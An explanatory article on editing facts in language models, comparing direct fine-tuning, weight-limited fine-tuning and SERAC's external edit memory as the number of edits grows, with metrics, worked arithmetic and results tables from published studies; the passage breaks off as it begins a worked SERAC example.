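# Editing facts in language models: how fine-tuning and SERAC compare as the number of edits grows

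## What a factual edit is and how editors are scored

Knowledge editing, also called model editing, means changing particular facts that a language model gives as answers without changing its other behaviour. A language model is a neural network that continues text. It has no list of facts to correct, because its answers come from its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts until the network predicts its training text well.

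Direct fine-tuning, the simplest way to edit, continues ordinary training on the new facts and sets no limit on how far the weights may move. Projected fine-tuning also trains on the new facts, but at every step it maps the weights, or the update to them, back into an allowed set. SERAC, a system from 2022, leaves the weights unchanged and stores the edits in an external memory. How the three compare depends a good deal on the number of edits (ten, hundreds or thousands) and on what one measures.

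### Why facts go out of date

Andy Burnham became prime minister of the United Kingdom on 20 July 2026, according to the government's page *The Rt Hon Andy Burnham MP* (2026). He replaced Keir Starmer, who left office that day (*Keir Starmer's final speech as Prime Minister*, 2026). A model whose training text ends in early 2026 will still answer "Keir Starmer" when asked who the prime minister is, because its weights reflect that text. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) uses the same office as an example, saying that a model from 2019 might still assign a higher probability to Theresa May than to Boris Johnson.

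One remedy is to train the model again. In *Aging with GRACE*, Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022) put the training of Meta's LLaMA model at 21 days on 2,048 processors and more than $2.4 million, which is too much to spend on updating one fact, such as who is prime minister. Adding the new fact to the prompt costs almost nothing, but Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), who introduced SERAC in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, point out that models do not always follow what the prompt contains.

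Changing a fact by editing the weights directly requires some idea of where the model stores it. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, stores facts. They gave it prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", added noise to the subject's name so that the model lost the answer, and then restored its internal states one at a time to see which brought the answer back. Over 1,000 statements, the noise cut the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last piece of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of that effect ran through the middle feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately. Editors that change weights can therefore target these layers, but the same matrices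 also process every other subject.

### The edit and its scope

An edit is a request to change one fact, usually given as a question $x_e$ and its new answer $y_e$, such as "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" and "Andy Burnham". *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) defines an editor as a method that constructs a change $\Delta\theta$ to the weights $\theta$, producing a model with weights $\theta + \Delta\theta$. Read strictly, this definition excludes SERAC. *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) instead requires the edited model to give the new answer wherever the edit applies and its old answer everywhere else. This definition covers both fine-tuning and SERAC because it is based on the model's behaviour.

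The scope of an edit is the set of inputs whose correct answer changes because of it. The SERAC paper separates easy from hard inputs both inside and outside the scope, and the prime minister example can illustrate all four kinds.

| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| In scope | Who is the UK PM? (Andy Burnham) | True or false: Keir Starmer is the UK PM. (False) |
| Out of scope | What sports team does Messi play for? | Who is the prime minister of Canada? |

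A hard in-scope input requires some reasoning to get from the edit to the correct answer, which may share no words with the edit's new answer. A hard out-of-scope input resembles the edit but has nothing to do with it. "Who was UK prime minister on 1 July 2026?" is harder still, because the correct answer is still Keir Starmer after the edit.

An edit's scope is not always clear. Burnham also became leader of the Labour Party, on 16 July 2026, and it is debatable whether an edit that changes the prime minister should also change the answer to "Who leads the Labour Party?" The new answer does not follow logically from the edit, though most people would infer it. Mitchell and colleagues accept that the correct scope may be ambiguous, and their editor learns it from examples of inputs inside and outside it.

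The scope of $k$ edits is the union of their individual scopes. As $k$ grows, an unrelated question is more likely to lie close to the border of one of these scopes. After ten edits about heads of government, for example, a question about any other head of government is a hard out-of-scope case.

### The formulas

Write $f$ for the model before editing and $f_e$ for the model after it. For any set $A$ of questions with their desired answers, let

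$$\mathrm{Acc}(A) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{(x,y)\in A} \mathbb{1}[f_e(x) = y]$$

be the share that the edited model answers as desired (the symbol $\mathbb{1}$ counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise). Yao and colleagues use this one quantity on three sets:

- edit success, or reliability, is $\mathrm{Acc}(E)$, where $E$ holds the edited questions themselves;
- generalization is $\mathrm{Acc}(N)$, where $N$ holds rephrased versions of them;
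- portability is $\mathrm{Acc}(P)$, where $P$ holds questions that require using the edited fact.

The other two formulas compare the edited model with its former self on a set $O$ of out-of-scope questions:

$$\text{locality} = \frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{x\in O} \mathbb{1}[f_e(x) = f(x)]$$

$$\text{drawdown} = \frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{x\in O} \mathbb{1}[f_e(x) \neq f(x)]$$

When measured on the same inputs, drawdown equals one minus locality. Both measure whether the model's answers changed after the edit, regardless of whether they were correct. If the model wrongly named Sydney as Australia's capital before the edit, it passes by naming Sydney again.

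Papers define "edit success" differently. The SERAC paper averages it over in-scope inputs, including rephrased questions and, in its harder test, questions about entailed facts. Counting only $E$ usually gives a higher number for the same editor. Researchers also disagree about how the model should produce $f_e(x)$ during scoring, and the 2025 QAEdit study centres on this dispute.

Portability is easy to test unfairly, because a question may depend on a fact the model never learned. Yao and colleagues ask three kinds of question. They replace the subject with an alias ("Who is Britain's prime minister?"), reverse the relation ("Of which country is Andy Burnham prime minister?") or add one step of inference ("Of which city-region was the UK's prime minister once mayor?", to which the answer is Greater Manchester). For the inference questions, they first check that the unedited model can supply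 the linking fact. Burnham was mayor from 2017, so an older model may well pass that check. A question about the prime minister's constituency would be a bad choice, because Burnham became the member for Makerfield only in June 2026, and a model could learn the edit perfectly and still be unable to answer. The reversed question counts towards portability for Yao and colleagues but towards edit success in the harder SERAC test.

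### Ten edits, worked through

Suppose a tester makes ten edits to one model, then asks 20 in-scope questions (the ten edited ones and one rephrasing of each) and 50 out-of-scope questions. The edited model gives the requested answer to all ten edited questions and to six of the rephrasings. Four of its 50 out-of-scope answers differ from before. Counted as in the SERAC paper:

$$\text{edit success} = \frac{16}{20} = 0.80, \qquad \text{drawdown} = \frac{4}{50} = 0.08$$

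$$\text{edit success} - \text{drawdown} = 0.72$$

Yao and colleagues would report the same result as edit success 1.00, generalization 0.60 and locality 0.92.

Mitchell and colleagues plot the difference as they vary the number of edits. This single number is convenient because a perfect editor gets 1, and an editor that does nothing gets 0 if all the old answers were wrong. But it doesn't show the trade-off between successful edits and side effects. An editor that gets 18 of 20 in-scope answers right and changes nine of 50 outside answers also scores $0.90 - 0.18 = 0.72$, with more than twice the side effects of the first editor. The first editor is probably the better choice for patching a few facts in a model that people already rely on.

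A locality score covers only a sample of questions, so researchers also check for broader damage by measuring general capability, the edited model's score on ordinary benchmarks unrelated to the edits. Yao and colleagues use PIQA, a set of two-choice questions about everyday physics on which guessing gets 50%. Damage can also show in the text a model writes. Meng and colleagues directly fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, on the invented fact that Garth Knox comes from Frankfurt. The model then wrote that his parents were "from Frankfurt Frankfurt Frankfurt Frankfurt", although this method scored 100% on edit success over their 2,000 test records.

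### zsRE and CounterFact

Many of the edits in this literature come from two datasets. zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction) is a question-answering set whose rephrasings are made by translating a question into another language and back. In one record printed by Meng and colleagues, the question is "What year was Panzer 58 commissioned?" and the answer is 1958. The rephrasing is "What year was the date for the launch of the Panzer 58?", and the unrelated question is about when the Wave Hill walk-off ended.

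Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records, to test harder edits. Its requested facts are false, so the model initially gives them low probability. One record changes the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. It comes with two rephrased prompts and ten "neighbourhood" prompts about other organisations that are in Ankara, such as the Turkish Red Crescent. An editor that has only taught the model to say "Glasgow" after "headquartered in" will fail the neighbourhood prompts.

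zsRE draws its unrelated questions at random, which makes them a weak test for damage. Meng and colleagues directly fine-tuned one layer of GPT-2 XL for each edit, and accuracy on zsRE's unrelated questions barely moved, from 24.2% to 23.2%. On CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts the score fell from 78.1% to 40.4%. The two scores are not the same measure: on CounterFact, Meng and colleagues check only whether the model gives the right one of two answers, old or new, the higher probability. Still, a gap that wide can't come from the scoring alone, and high locality on zsRE is weaker evidence than it looks.

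### Other editors that serve as comparisons

Several other methods turn up beside fine-tuning and SERAC in the tests.

- ENN (editable neural networks, 2020) trains the base model in advance so that ordinary fine-tuning on a single example will later produce a useful edit.
- MEND, the method of Mitchell and colleagues in 2021, trains small networks that convert the raw fine-tuning gradient (the direction in which ordinary training would push the weights) into a more targeted update.
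- ROME, from Meng and colleagues, treats one middle feed-forward matrix as a store of keys and values and writes in one new pair by a simple algebraic change.
- MEMIT, which *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced, extends ROME by spreading the change over several layers, so that it can write thousands of facts at once.
- GRACE, from Hartvigsen and colleagues, leaves the weights alone and attaches a codebook to one layer, which substitutes a stored value whenever the layer's input comes close enough to a stored key.
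- WISE, which *WISE* (2024) introduced, combines a side memory for edits with model merging, in an attempt to get reliability, generalization and locality together over long runs of edits.

### Many edits: in a batch or in sequence

Batch editing applies many edits at once. Sequential editing applies them one after another to the same model without resetting it, so that edit $t$ starts from whatever the previous edits have left:

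$$f_t = \mathrm{Edit}(f_{t-1}, e_t)$$

Applying edits all at once generally gives a different result from applying them one after another if the editor changes weights, because each update in a sequence starts from weights that earlier updates have changed. An editor that only adds each request to a list gives the same result either way.

Yao and colleagues describe a third procedure as the default in the field, in which evaluators make one edit, score the model, undo the edit, and go on to the next test item. A result "on 1,000 edits" may then be the average over 1,000 models with one edit each. The procedure scores $\mathrm{Edit}(f_0, e_t)$ for each $t$, always starting from the unedited model $f_0$, so it never tests a hundredth edit on top of 99 others. With a reset after every edit, ROME on GPT-J scored above 99% for both edit success and locality on zsRE. When the edits were applied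 in sequence, its performance held for up to about ten edits but had degraded by 100. After 100 sequential CounterFact edits, the same model scored 52% on PIQA, close to guessing.

*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) gives more direct evidence that the accumulation of edits matters. Scores on neighbouring facts declined steadily as edits were added, and at some point a single edit could disable the model. The same edit did not cause a collapse when it was made first, on the fresh model, so a test that resets the model after each edit would have missed the problem.

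An editor can succeed at each edit but lose the early ones later, so Hartvigsen and colleagues, who define the task as hundreds to thousands of edits to one model, also score every edit after the last one is made. They ran 1,000 sequential zsRE edits on a T5 model with 60 million weights and measured F1, a word-overlap score from 0 to 1. Before editing, the model scored 0.31 on the questions to be edited and 0.72 on its original test data. Continual direct fine-tuning raised the score on the edited questions to 0.82 but lowered the score on the original data to 0.56. Defer, a baseline they adapted from SERAC, left both scores where they were, at 0.31 and 0.72, so it had changed almost nothing. GRACE reached 0.96 on the edited questions and 0.69 on the original data. Defer's failure is not good evidence against SERAC, though, because SERAC needs a training set of example edits and this test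 did not allow one.

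## Fine-tuning with and without a limit on weight changes: Zhu and colleagues, 2020

Direct fine-tuning needs only the edits themselves, with no training set of example edits and no extra network. To make one edit, an engineer gives the model the question $x_e$ and computes a loss, which is large when the model gives the new answer $y_e$ a low probability:

$$L(x_e;\theta) = -\log p_\theta(y_e \mid x_e)$$

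If the model gives "Andy Burnham" a probability of 0.001, the loss is 6.9. At a probability of 0.97 it is 0.03. The engineer then computes the gradient of the loss and moves every trainable weight a little way in the direction that lowers it, with a learning rate $\eta$ setting the size of the step:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(x_e;\theta)$$

These two steps repeat until a stopping condition is met. Meng and colleagues, for example, stopped once the loss had fallen to 0.03. If several edits are made at once, the loss is the average over all of them.

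Nothing in this procedure refers to any other fact. Take another question $x'$ whose old answer should stay, and write $L(x';\theta)$ for the loss on that old answer. One gradient step changes it by approximately

$$\Delta L(x') \approx -\eta\,\nabla L(x';\theta)\cdot\nabla L(x_e;\theta)$$

The same matrices process both questions, so this product is rarely zero. When it is negative, learning the edit makes the old answer to $x'$ less likely, but training still continues until the edit meets the stopping rule.

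Fine-tuning a model to change some facts can make it get almost every other fact wrong. In *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models*, Zhu, Rawat and colleagues (2020) changed 32 facts in BERT-Base, a 2018 model with 110 million weights that fills in blanks in sentences. Beforehand, it answered 50.50% of their test questions correctly. After direct fine-tuning of the last of its 12 blocks, it gave the new answer to 82.50% of the questions about changed facts, but answered only 1.12% of the questions about unchanged facts correctly. Accuracy on the unchanged facts was 0.37% when only the first block was trained and 15.09% when only a middle block was trained. Training one block instead of the whole network therefore did little by itself to protect the unchanged facts.

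### Keeping the weights close to where they started

Ideally, an engineer would minimise the loss on the edits while forbidding the average loss on all other facts to rise by more than a small amount. Checking that condition at every step means running the model over the training sentences for every other fact, more than a million of them in one of the datasets. Zhu and colleagues replaced it with a condition that costs almost nothing to check. For $m$ training examples of the changed facts, they solved

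$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L(x_i;\theta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\theta-\theta_0\| \le \delta$$

where $\theta_0$ holds the original weights and $\delta$ is the limit on how far the new ones may be from them.

Distance between weights can stand in for damage to other facts because a small change in the weights barely changes the loss on any given question. An appendix to the paper gives a more exact argument. If training has brought the model to a minimum of its loss on the other facts, the first-order effects of a small change $\Delta\theta$ cancel out across those facts, and their average loss rises by about $\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^\top H\,\Delta\theta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of that loss. Doubling the change roughly quadruples this increase, as long as the change stays small.

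The same formula exposes a weakness, because $H$ makes some directions far more costly than others, and a plain distance treats them all alike. Zhu and colleagues tried an approximate correction for this and found that it did no better than the plain limit. (CrispEdit, a method from 2026, projects by direction instead of distance.)

To enforce the limit they used projected gradient descent, which takes an ordinary step and then moves the weights to the nearest allowed point. They tried two ways of measuring distance. The $L_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single weight, so the projection clips each weight separately:

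$$\theta \leftarrow \theta_0 + \min\{\max\{\theta-\theta_0,\,-\delta\},\,\delta\}$$

The $L_2$ distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, and the projection shrinks the whole change by one factor:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta_0 + (\theta-\theta_0)\,\min\left\{\frac{\delta}{\|\theta-\theta_0\|_2},\,1\right\}$$

Suppose a network has two weights, $\theta_0 = (0.50, -0.20)$, and an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.01 on how far each weight can move. A gradient step moves the weights to $(0.53, -0.205)$. The first weight has moved by 0.03, so it is set back to 0.51. The second has moved by only 0.005, so it stays, and the result is $(0.51, -0.205)$.

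The $L_2$ limit applies to the length of the change, which is $\sqrt{0.03^2 + 0.005^2} \approx 0.0304$, about three times the limit of $0.01$. The projection multiplies both components of the change by $0.01/0.0304 \approx 0.329$, so the new weights are roughly $(0.5099, -0.2016)$. This keeps the direction of the change, whereas clipping shifts it towards the weights that had moved least.

The same $\delta$ allows a much larger overall change as an $L_\infty$ limit than as an $L_2$ limit. A BERT-Base block has about seven million weights, so an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.002 permits an $L_2$ distance of up to $0.002\times\sqrt{7{,}000{,}000}\approx 5.3$. Zhu and colleagues got more stable results with the $L_\infty$ limit, and most later work on editing adopted it.

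### What the 2020 tests measured

Besides BERT-Base, they edited BERT-Large (340 million weights), ALBERT-XXLarge (235 million, with every block sharing the same weights) and FaE, which adds a symbolic memory of facts to BERT-Base. In the main tests, they first fine-tuned each model on the original facts and then changed some of those facts.

Zhu and colleagues took their facts from zsRE and from T-REx, a set of 34,039 facts in 41 relations with supporting sentences from Wikipedia. To change a fact, they replaced its answer with another from the same relation in every supporting sentence. For example, T-REx includes the fact that Natalie Lowe was born in Sydney. The model trains on a Wikipedia sentence that calls her a professional dancer from "____", where the blank should now be filled with a new answer such as London. The test sentence is "Natalie Lowe was born in ____."

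Their two scores differ slightly from the standard measures. Accuracy on the changed facts is closer to generalization than to edit success, because the test sentence differs from the training sentence. Accuracy on the other facts counts correct answers, whereas locality counts unchanged ones. They averaged the two accuracies and, for each setting, picked the $\delta$ that gave the highest average. This average can rank a ruined model above an unedited one. The model ruined by direct fine-tuning got 82.50% on the changed facts and 1.12% on the others, for an average of 41.8, while an unedited model would average only about 25.

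### Results as the limit and the number of facts vary

The effect of $\delta$ is easiest to see in a run on BERT-Base without the preliminary fine-tuning. The model started at 28.85% accuracy on all facts, and Zhu and colleagues then trained its first block on 32 changed facts.

| Limit on each weight | Accuracy on changed facts | Accuracy on other facts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 15.63% | 27.78% |
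| 0.002 | 58.13% | 23.51% |
| 0.004 | 71.25% | 17.69% |
| None | 75.00% | 0.30% |

Removing the limit raised accuracy on the changed facts by less than four points, and the model lost nearly all its accuracy on the other facts. This is the strongest argument for projected fine-tuning, since most of the damage came from training that was hardly needed to make the edits. But even with the limit of 0.004, changing 32 facts reduced the original accuracy by more than a third.

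BERT-Base started at 50.50% on T-REx. The results below use the preliminary fine-tuning and the best block and limit for each case.

| Facts changed | Best block | Accuracy on changed facts | Accuracy on other facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | Last | 77.84% | 43.40% |
| 512 | First | 72.85% | 21.06% |

Edit success fell by five points as the number of edits rose sixteenfold, while accuracy on the other facts halved. With fewer edits, the model learned about 25 new answers and lost about 2,400 correct ones. With more edits, it learned about 373 and lost about 9,900. The loss per new answer fell from nearly 100 to 26, but a user would notice that the model had lost more than half of its correct answers after changes to 1.5% of its facts.

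In runs on zsRE with 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 facts, both accuracies also fell, with a larger drop on the other facts. Zhu and colleagues attributed this to the small capacity of a single block. That is probably only part of the explanation, because they also found that training a well-chosen block generally beat training the entire network, which has far more capacity.

Results for the other models varied a good deal. With 32 facts changed, BERT-Large reached 72.80% accuracy on those facts, while its accuracy on the rest fell from 51.39% to 44.70%. ALBERT, whose blocks cannot be trained individually, reached 75.42% on the changed facts, but its accuracy on the rest fell from 47.96% to 25.56%.

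As a remedy, Zhu and colleagues tried training on some unchanged facts too. In a test with 512 facts, they used as many examples of unchanged facts as of changed ones in every training step. This barely helped, and when they trained the first block, accuracy on the other facts was lower with the mixture (18.51%) than without it (21.06%). Their explanation is that training still favoured the edits heavily, because it went over the changed facts ten times but covered only about a tenth of the sentences for the others.

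In two tests, Zhu and colleagues stored edits outside the ordinary weights. When they changed only FaE's symbolic memory, its accuracy on the other facts stayed at 60.38%, but only 46.88% of the changed facts took effect because the weights still held the old answers. Adding some projected fine-tuning raised that share to 75.00% but lowered accuracy on the other facts by three points.

The second method tested was a lookup table, which supplied a stored answer whenever the model's internal representation of a question was close enough to a stored one. It scored no higher than 12.50% on 32 changed facts. BERT forms similar representations of blanks that have the same answer, so a table that changes Charles Darwin's birthplace from the UK to France tends to change William Shakespeare's as well. An external memory leaves the model's weights unchanged, but it still has to match each question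 to the right edit.

### One limit for all the edits, or a new one for each

Zhu and colleagues trained on all the changed facts together and measured $\delta$ from the original weights, so all the edits shared a single limit. Each edit therefore had a smaller share of the allowed weight change with 512 edits than with 32, and raising the limit would have done more damage to the other facts.

Sequential editing leaves a choice that the 2020 tests did not face. Suppose a second edit pushes the two example weights by the same $(0.03, -0.005)$ as the first, starting from $(0.51, -0.205)$. With the limit still measured from $\theta_0$, the projection returns $(0.51, -0.21)$. The first weight had already used up its budget, and now the second has too. If the limit starts afresh at each edit, the result is $(0.52, -0.21)$. After 100 such edits the shared budget still gives $(0.51, -0.21)$, and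 the renewed one gives $(1.50, -0.70)$. In general, $k$ edits with a renewed limit guarantee only

$$\|\theta_k-\theta_0\|_\infty \le k\delta$$

Real edits don't all change a weight in the same direction. If the signs of the changes were random, a weight would typically drift by about $\sqrt{k}\,\delta$ after $k$ edits, which is 0.1 after 100 edits and still ten times the original limit. So renewing the limit for each edit leaves room for new edits but lets damage add up, whereas under a single limit shared by all edits, later edits tend to fail or undo earlier ones.

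The ROME paper's version clamps each weight to within a fixed distance of its value before the edit. Meng and colleagues made each test edit on a fresh model, so this limit was the same as one measured from the original model. The two limits differ when someone runs the procedure repeatedly on one model. If the software measures the limit from the weights it receives, the limit resets at every call. A score for limited fine-tuning after hundreds of sequential edits is therefore a test of Zhu's constraint only if the experimenters measured the limit from the original model throughout.

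Applying the limit afresh to each edit keeps the size of the edited weights from growing faster than linearly, though even linear growth may be too much after thousands of edits. In *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Sequential Model Editing*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) proved that without any control, the usual update rules of editors that locate a fact and then rewrite it can make the size of these weights grow exponentially over a sequence of edits. They also found that this growth went together with sudden collapse of the model.

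### How later papers changed the baseline

De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, objected to limiting how far the weights can move. They argued that a neural network is highly non-linear, so a tiny change in the weights can produce completely different outputs for many inputs. Their editor, KnowledgeEditor, is a second network that predicts the weight change for a given edit. They trained it under a limit on how far the model's output probabilities could move on a sample of other inputs. They also objected to scoring an edited model by whether it gets other facts right, as Zhu and colleagues had done, and proposed "retain accuracy", which later papers call locality.

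Their argument shows that keeping the weights close to their original values doesn't guarantee that the model's other answers stay the same. Still, Meng and colleagues later found that a limit on weight changes protected nearby facts better than KnowledgeEditor did. After single CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL, the model preferred the correct old answer on 70.3% of neighbourhood prompts under the limit and 30.9% with KnowledgeEditor. When they trained KnowledgeEditor on CounterFact, its figure fell to 6.9%. KnowledgeEditor limits changes to the model's outputs on a sample of questions, which protects similar questions, but CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts are harder than most.

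Meng and colleagues used two fine-tuning baselines. FT directly fine-tunes one matrix in one feed-forward layer, called the down-projection (a name unrelated to projecting weights back into an allowed set). FT+L adds the $L_\infty$ limit on weight changes.

| Model and method | Edited prompts | Rephrased prompts | Neighbourhood prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, FT | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
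| GPT-2 XL, FT+L | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| GPT-J, FT | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| GPT-J, FT+L | 99.6% | 47.9% | 78.6% |

Before any edit, the neighbourhood scores were 78.1% for GPT-2 XL and 83.0% for GPT-J. Limiting the weight changes prevented most of the drop from fine-tuning, but the edits then failed on about half the rephrased prompts. After an FT+L edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote in one continuation that he worked on vaccines and in another that he discovered radium.

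The settings help to explain this. Meng and colleagues used the Adam optimiser, which divides each weight's gradient by its size, so the first step moves nearly every weight by about the learning rate, which was 0.0005. The limit was also 0.0005 for GPT-2 XL and 0.00005 for GPT-J, so nearly every weight in the matrix reaches its limit at the first step. On GPT-J, FT+L nearly amounts to moving each weight up or down by the same tiny amount, which is enough to change the answer to one exact prompt but apparently not much more.

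*Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (2024) also casts doubt on limiting the size of weight changes. It tested such limits, batch editing, editing several layers and extra training data as remedies for tying the new answer too closely to the prompt. It concluded that these common remedies are ineffective in knowledge editing.

### What FT-L and FT-M mean

Later papers usually call this baseline FT-L, but the label has become ambiguous. The ROME paper uses the L for fine-tuning with the $L_\infty$ limit. In *FT Vs. FT-L key hyperparameters*, asimokby (2024) asked the maintainers of the open-source toolkit EasyEdit whether switching the limit off was enough to turn FT-L into FT. A maintainer answered that FT-L in EasyEdit means tuning the feed-forward weights of one layer. Under that definition, a result labeled FT-L may come from direct fine-tuning with no limit.

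FT-M is a variant that EasyEdit added in March 2024. It too trains one feed-forward layer, but it computes the loss on the new answer and masks out the original text, and EasyEdit's release notes rate it above the FT-L in ROME. (In the 2020 paper "FTM" means something else, training on the modified facts only.)

Which tokens (words or pieces of words) enter the loss may matter as much as the limit does. *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (2025) lists this first among four factors that affect fine-tuning editors. The loss can use the final prediction token alone or all the tokens of the target. Suppose the answer is "Andy Burnham" and the loss uses only the prediction right after the question, with both "Andy" and "Burnham" as its targets. The model can do no better than give each word a probability of one half, so the average loss never falls below $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, and a rule that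 stops training at 0.03 never takes effect. A loss over the whole answer trains the model to predict "Andy" after the question and "Burnham" after "Andy", and both probabilities can approach 1.

| Label | Weights it trains | Loss | Limit on the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTM, Zhu and colleagues | One block or all of them | Blanked-out answer | Hard limit from the original weights |
| FT, Meng and colleagues | One feed-forward matrix | New answer | None |
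| FT+L, Meng and colleagues | One feed-forward matrix | New answer | Hard limit from the weights before the edit |
| FT-L, as EasyEdit's maintainer defined it | Feed-forward weights of one layer | New answer | Not part of the definition |
| FT-M, EasyEdit | One feed-forward layer | New answer, other text masked | Not part of the definition |

Fine-tuning results from the same toolkit may not be comparable either. In February 2024, a user on EasyEdit's issue tracker suggested that a bug fix would make the toolkit's fine-tuning results noticeably different from those already published, and haoyuwangwhy (2024) agreed. Anyone comparing fine-tuning scores from before and after that date should check which version produced them.

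Direct fine-tuning looked much better once researchers changed what it trained on. *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (2024) reports that it matched or beat specialised editors at making many edits at once when the loss covered only the new answer and the training data included rephrased edits and unedited facts. Zhu and colleagues had gained almost nothing from adding unedited facts, but they had also kept the weights within a tight limit, and they suggested that some forgetting may be unavoidable under such a limit.

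### Ten thousand edits at once

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, the MEMIT paper, contains the largest early test of fine-tuning, with up to 10,000 edits applied to GPT-J in one batch. Its baseline, FT-W, trains only feed-forward layer 21 and uses weight decay, a penalty on large weights that discourages big changes without forbidding them. This differs from both FT+L, which sets a hard limit on weight changes, and plain FT, which sets none. The paper drops the hard limit because more edits need larger changes to the weights. The best strength of the penalty therefore depends heavily on the number of edits.

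The MEMIT researchers ran CounterFact batches of 17 sizes, from one edit to 10,000, but to save computation they tuned the penalty only for 10,000. The fine-tuning curve is therefore a fair test at its right-hand end, and it may well understate what fine-tuning could do with ten or a hundred edits. At 10,000 edits the scores on CounterFact were:

| Editor | Edited prompts | Rephrased prompts | Neighbourhood prompts | Fluency |
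|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited GPT-J | 15.2% | 17.7% | 83.5% | 622.4 |
| FT-W | 99.4% | 77.0% | 46.9% | 293.9 |
| ROME, one edit at a time | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.2% | 589.6 |
| MEMIT | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% | 619.9 |

Fluency here measures how varied the model's text is, and it falls when the text repeats itself. FT-W had the highest edit success and looked good in the first two columns, but the model could no longer write usable text.

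On zsRE, an edit counts as successful only if the new answer is the model's top choice, not just more probable than the old one. With 10,000 edits, FT-W reached 69.6% on the edited questions and 64.8% on the rephrased ones, while MEMIT reached 96.7% and 89.7%. FT-W was much faster, taking 29 minutes against more than seven hours for MEMIT. It also did far better than ROME (21.0%) and MEND (19.4%) on the edited questions, which the MEMIT paper attributes to fine-tuning on all the edits in a single run. LocFT-BF, from *Fine-Tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, later used the same idea, training on the whole set of edits in repeated passes.

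The neighbourhood score is surprisingly high compared with the single-edit results for the same layer of the same model. GPT-J still got 10.3% of neighbourhood prompts right after one direct fine-tuning edit, and 46.9% after 10,000 simultaneous edits. Some of the difference must come from the weight decay, but the variety of answers in a batch also helps. A model that trains only on "Glasgow" can lower its loss by answering "Glasgow" to everything. In a batch with thousands of different answers, that response would be wrong for nearly all the other edits. This variety does nothing to keep the model's writing intact, since every example in the batch is a short factual prompt.

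The MEMIT paper has no result for SERAC at any number of edits, because SERAC's code was not yet public.

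## SERAC: how it works, and its 2022 test on up to 75 edits

Fine-tuning puts every new fact into weights that also produce other answers. SERAC, short for "semi-parametric editing with a retrieval-augmented counterfactual model", leaves those weights unchanged. It keeps the edits in a list outside the model and checks whether one of them applies to each incoming question. Zhu and colleagues tried a similar approach with a lookup table in 2020, but it failed because BERT's internal representations were a poor guide to which questions an edit covers. For SERAC, Mitchell and colleagues trained a separate network to determine whether an edit applies.

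"Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale" argues against changing weights because a gradient carries too little information about an edit's scope. The gradient for "Who is the UK PM?" only indicates how to make one answer to that question more likely. If a different part of the network handles "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?", the gradient may barely change that part, although the edit should change both answers. A network that reads the text of the edit doesn't have this problem, but it has to learn from examples how edits and questions relate.

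### The memory and the two networks

SERAC wraps three components around the base model, which is the model that someone wants to edit.

- The edit memory is a list of edits $z_1, \dots, z_k$, each stored as text, usually a question followed by its new answer.
- The scope classifier $g_\phi(z, x)$ takes a stored edit $z$ and an incoming question $x$, and estimates the probability that $x$ is in the scope of $z$.
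- The counterfactual model $h_\psi(z, x)$ reads the edit and the question together and writes the answer that would be correct if the edit were true.

When a question arrives, the classifier scores it against every stored edit. Let $i^*$ be the edit with the highest score and $\beta = g_\phi(z_{i^*}, x)$ that score. The answer is then

$$\tilde f(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } \beta < 0.5 \\ h_\psi(z_{i^*}, x) & \text{if } \beta \ge 0.5 \end{cases}$$

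where $f$ is the unchanged base model. With an empty memory, SERAC simply returns the base model's answer.

The counterfactual model receives only one edit per question. This keeps edits from interfering with each other, but when a question depends on two edited facts, the model can use only one of them.

The classifier and the counterfactual model can both be small. In the question-answering tests, the base model was T5-large, with 770 million weights. The classifier was DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, and the counterfactual model was T5-small, which has about 60 million weights.

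### Two ways to score a question against an edit

The embedding classifier turns the edit into one vector, $e(z)$, and the question into another, $e(x)$. It treats the negative squared distance between them as the logarithm of a probability:

$$g_\phi(z, x) = \exp\left(-\|e(z) - e(x)\|^2\right)$$

A score of 0.5 corresponds to a squared distance of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, or a distance of about 0.83. Each stored edit therefore covers every question whose vector lies within that distance of its own. This cutoff is the same for all edits, so training has to place the vectors of an edit's rephrasings within it and those of other questions outside it.

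This method is fast because SERAC can compute an edit's vector once, when someone adds the edit, and store it. Each new question then needs only one run of the classifier network and $k$ distance calculations.

The cross-attention classifier takes the edit and the question as a single text, so it can compare them word by word before giving a score. It has to run again for every pair, so a memory of 1,000 edits means scoring 1,000 pairs for one question. Lin, a co-author of the SERAC paper, published code that joins each stored edit to each incoming question and runs the classifier on every combination.

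### An in-scope and an out-of-scope question

In their conference slides, Mitchell and colleagues give an example of a memory with three edits: the UK's prime minister is Boris Johnson, HCN (hydrogen cyanide) is poisonous, and Messi plays for Paris Saint-Germain. The system then receives two questions, "Is Messi at Barça?" and "Why is the sky blue?" The distances below are invented to show the arithmetic.

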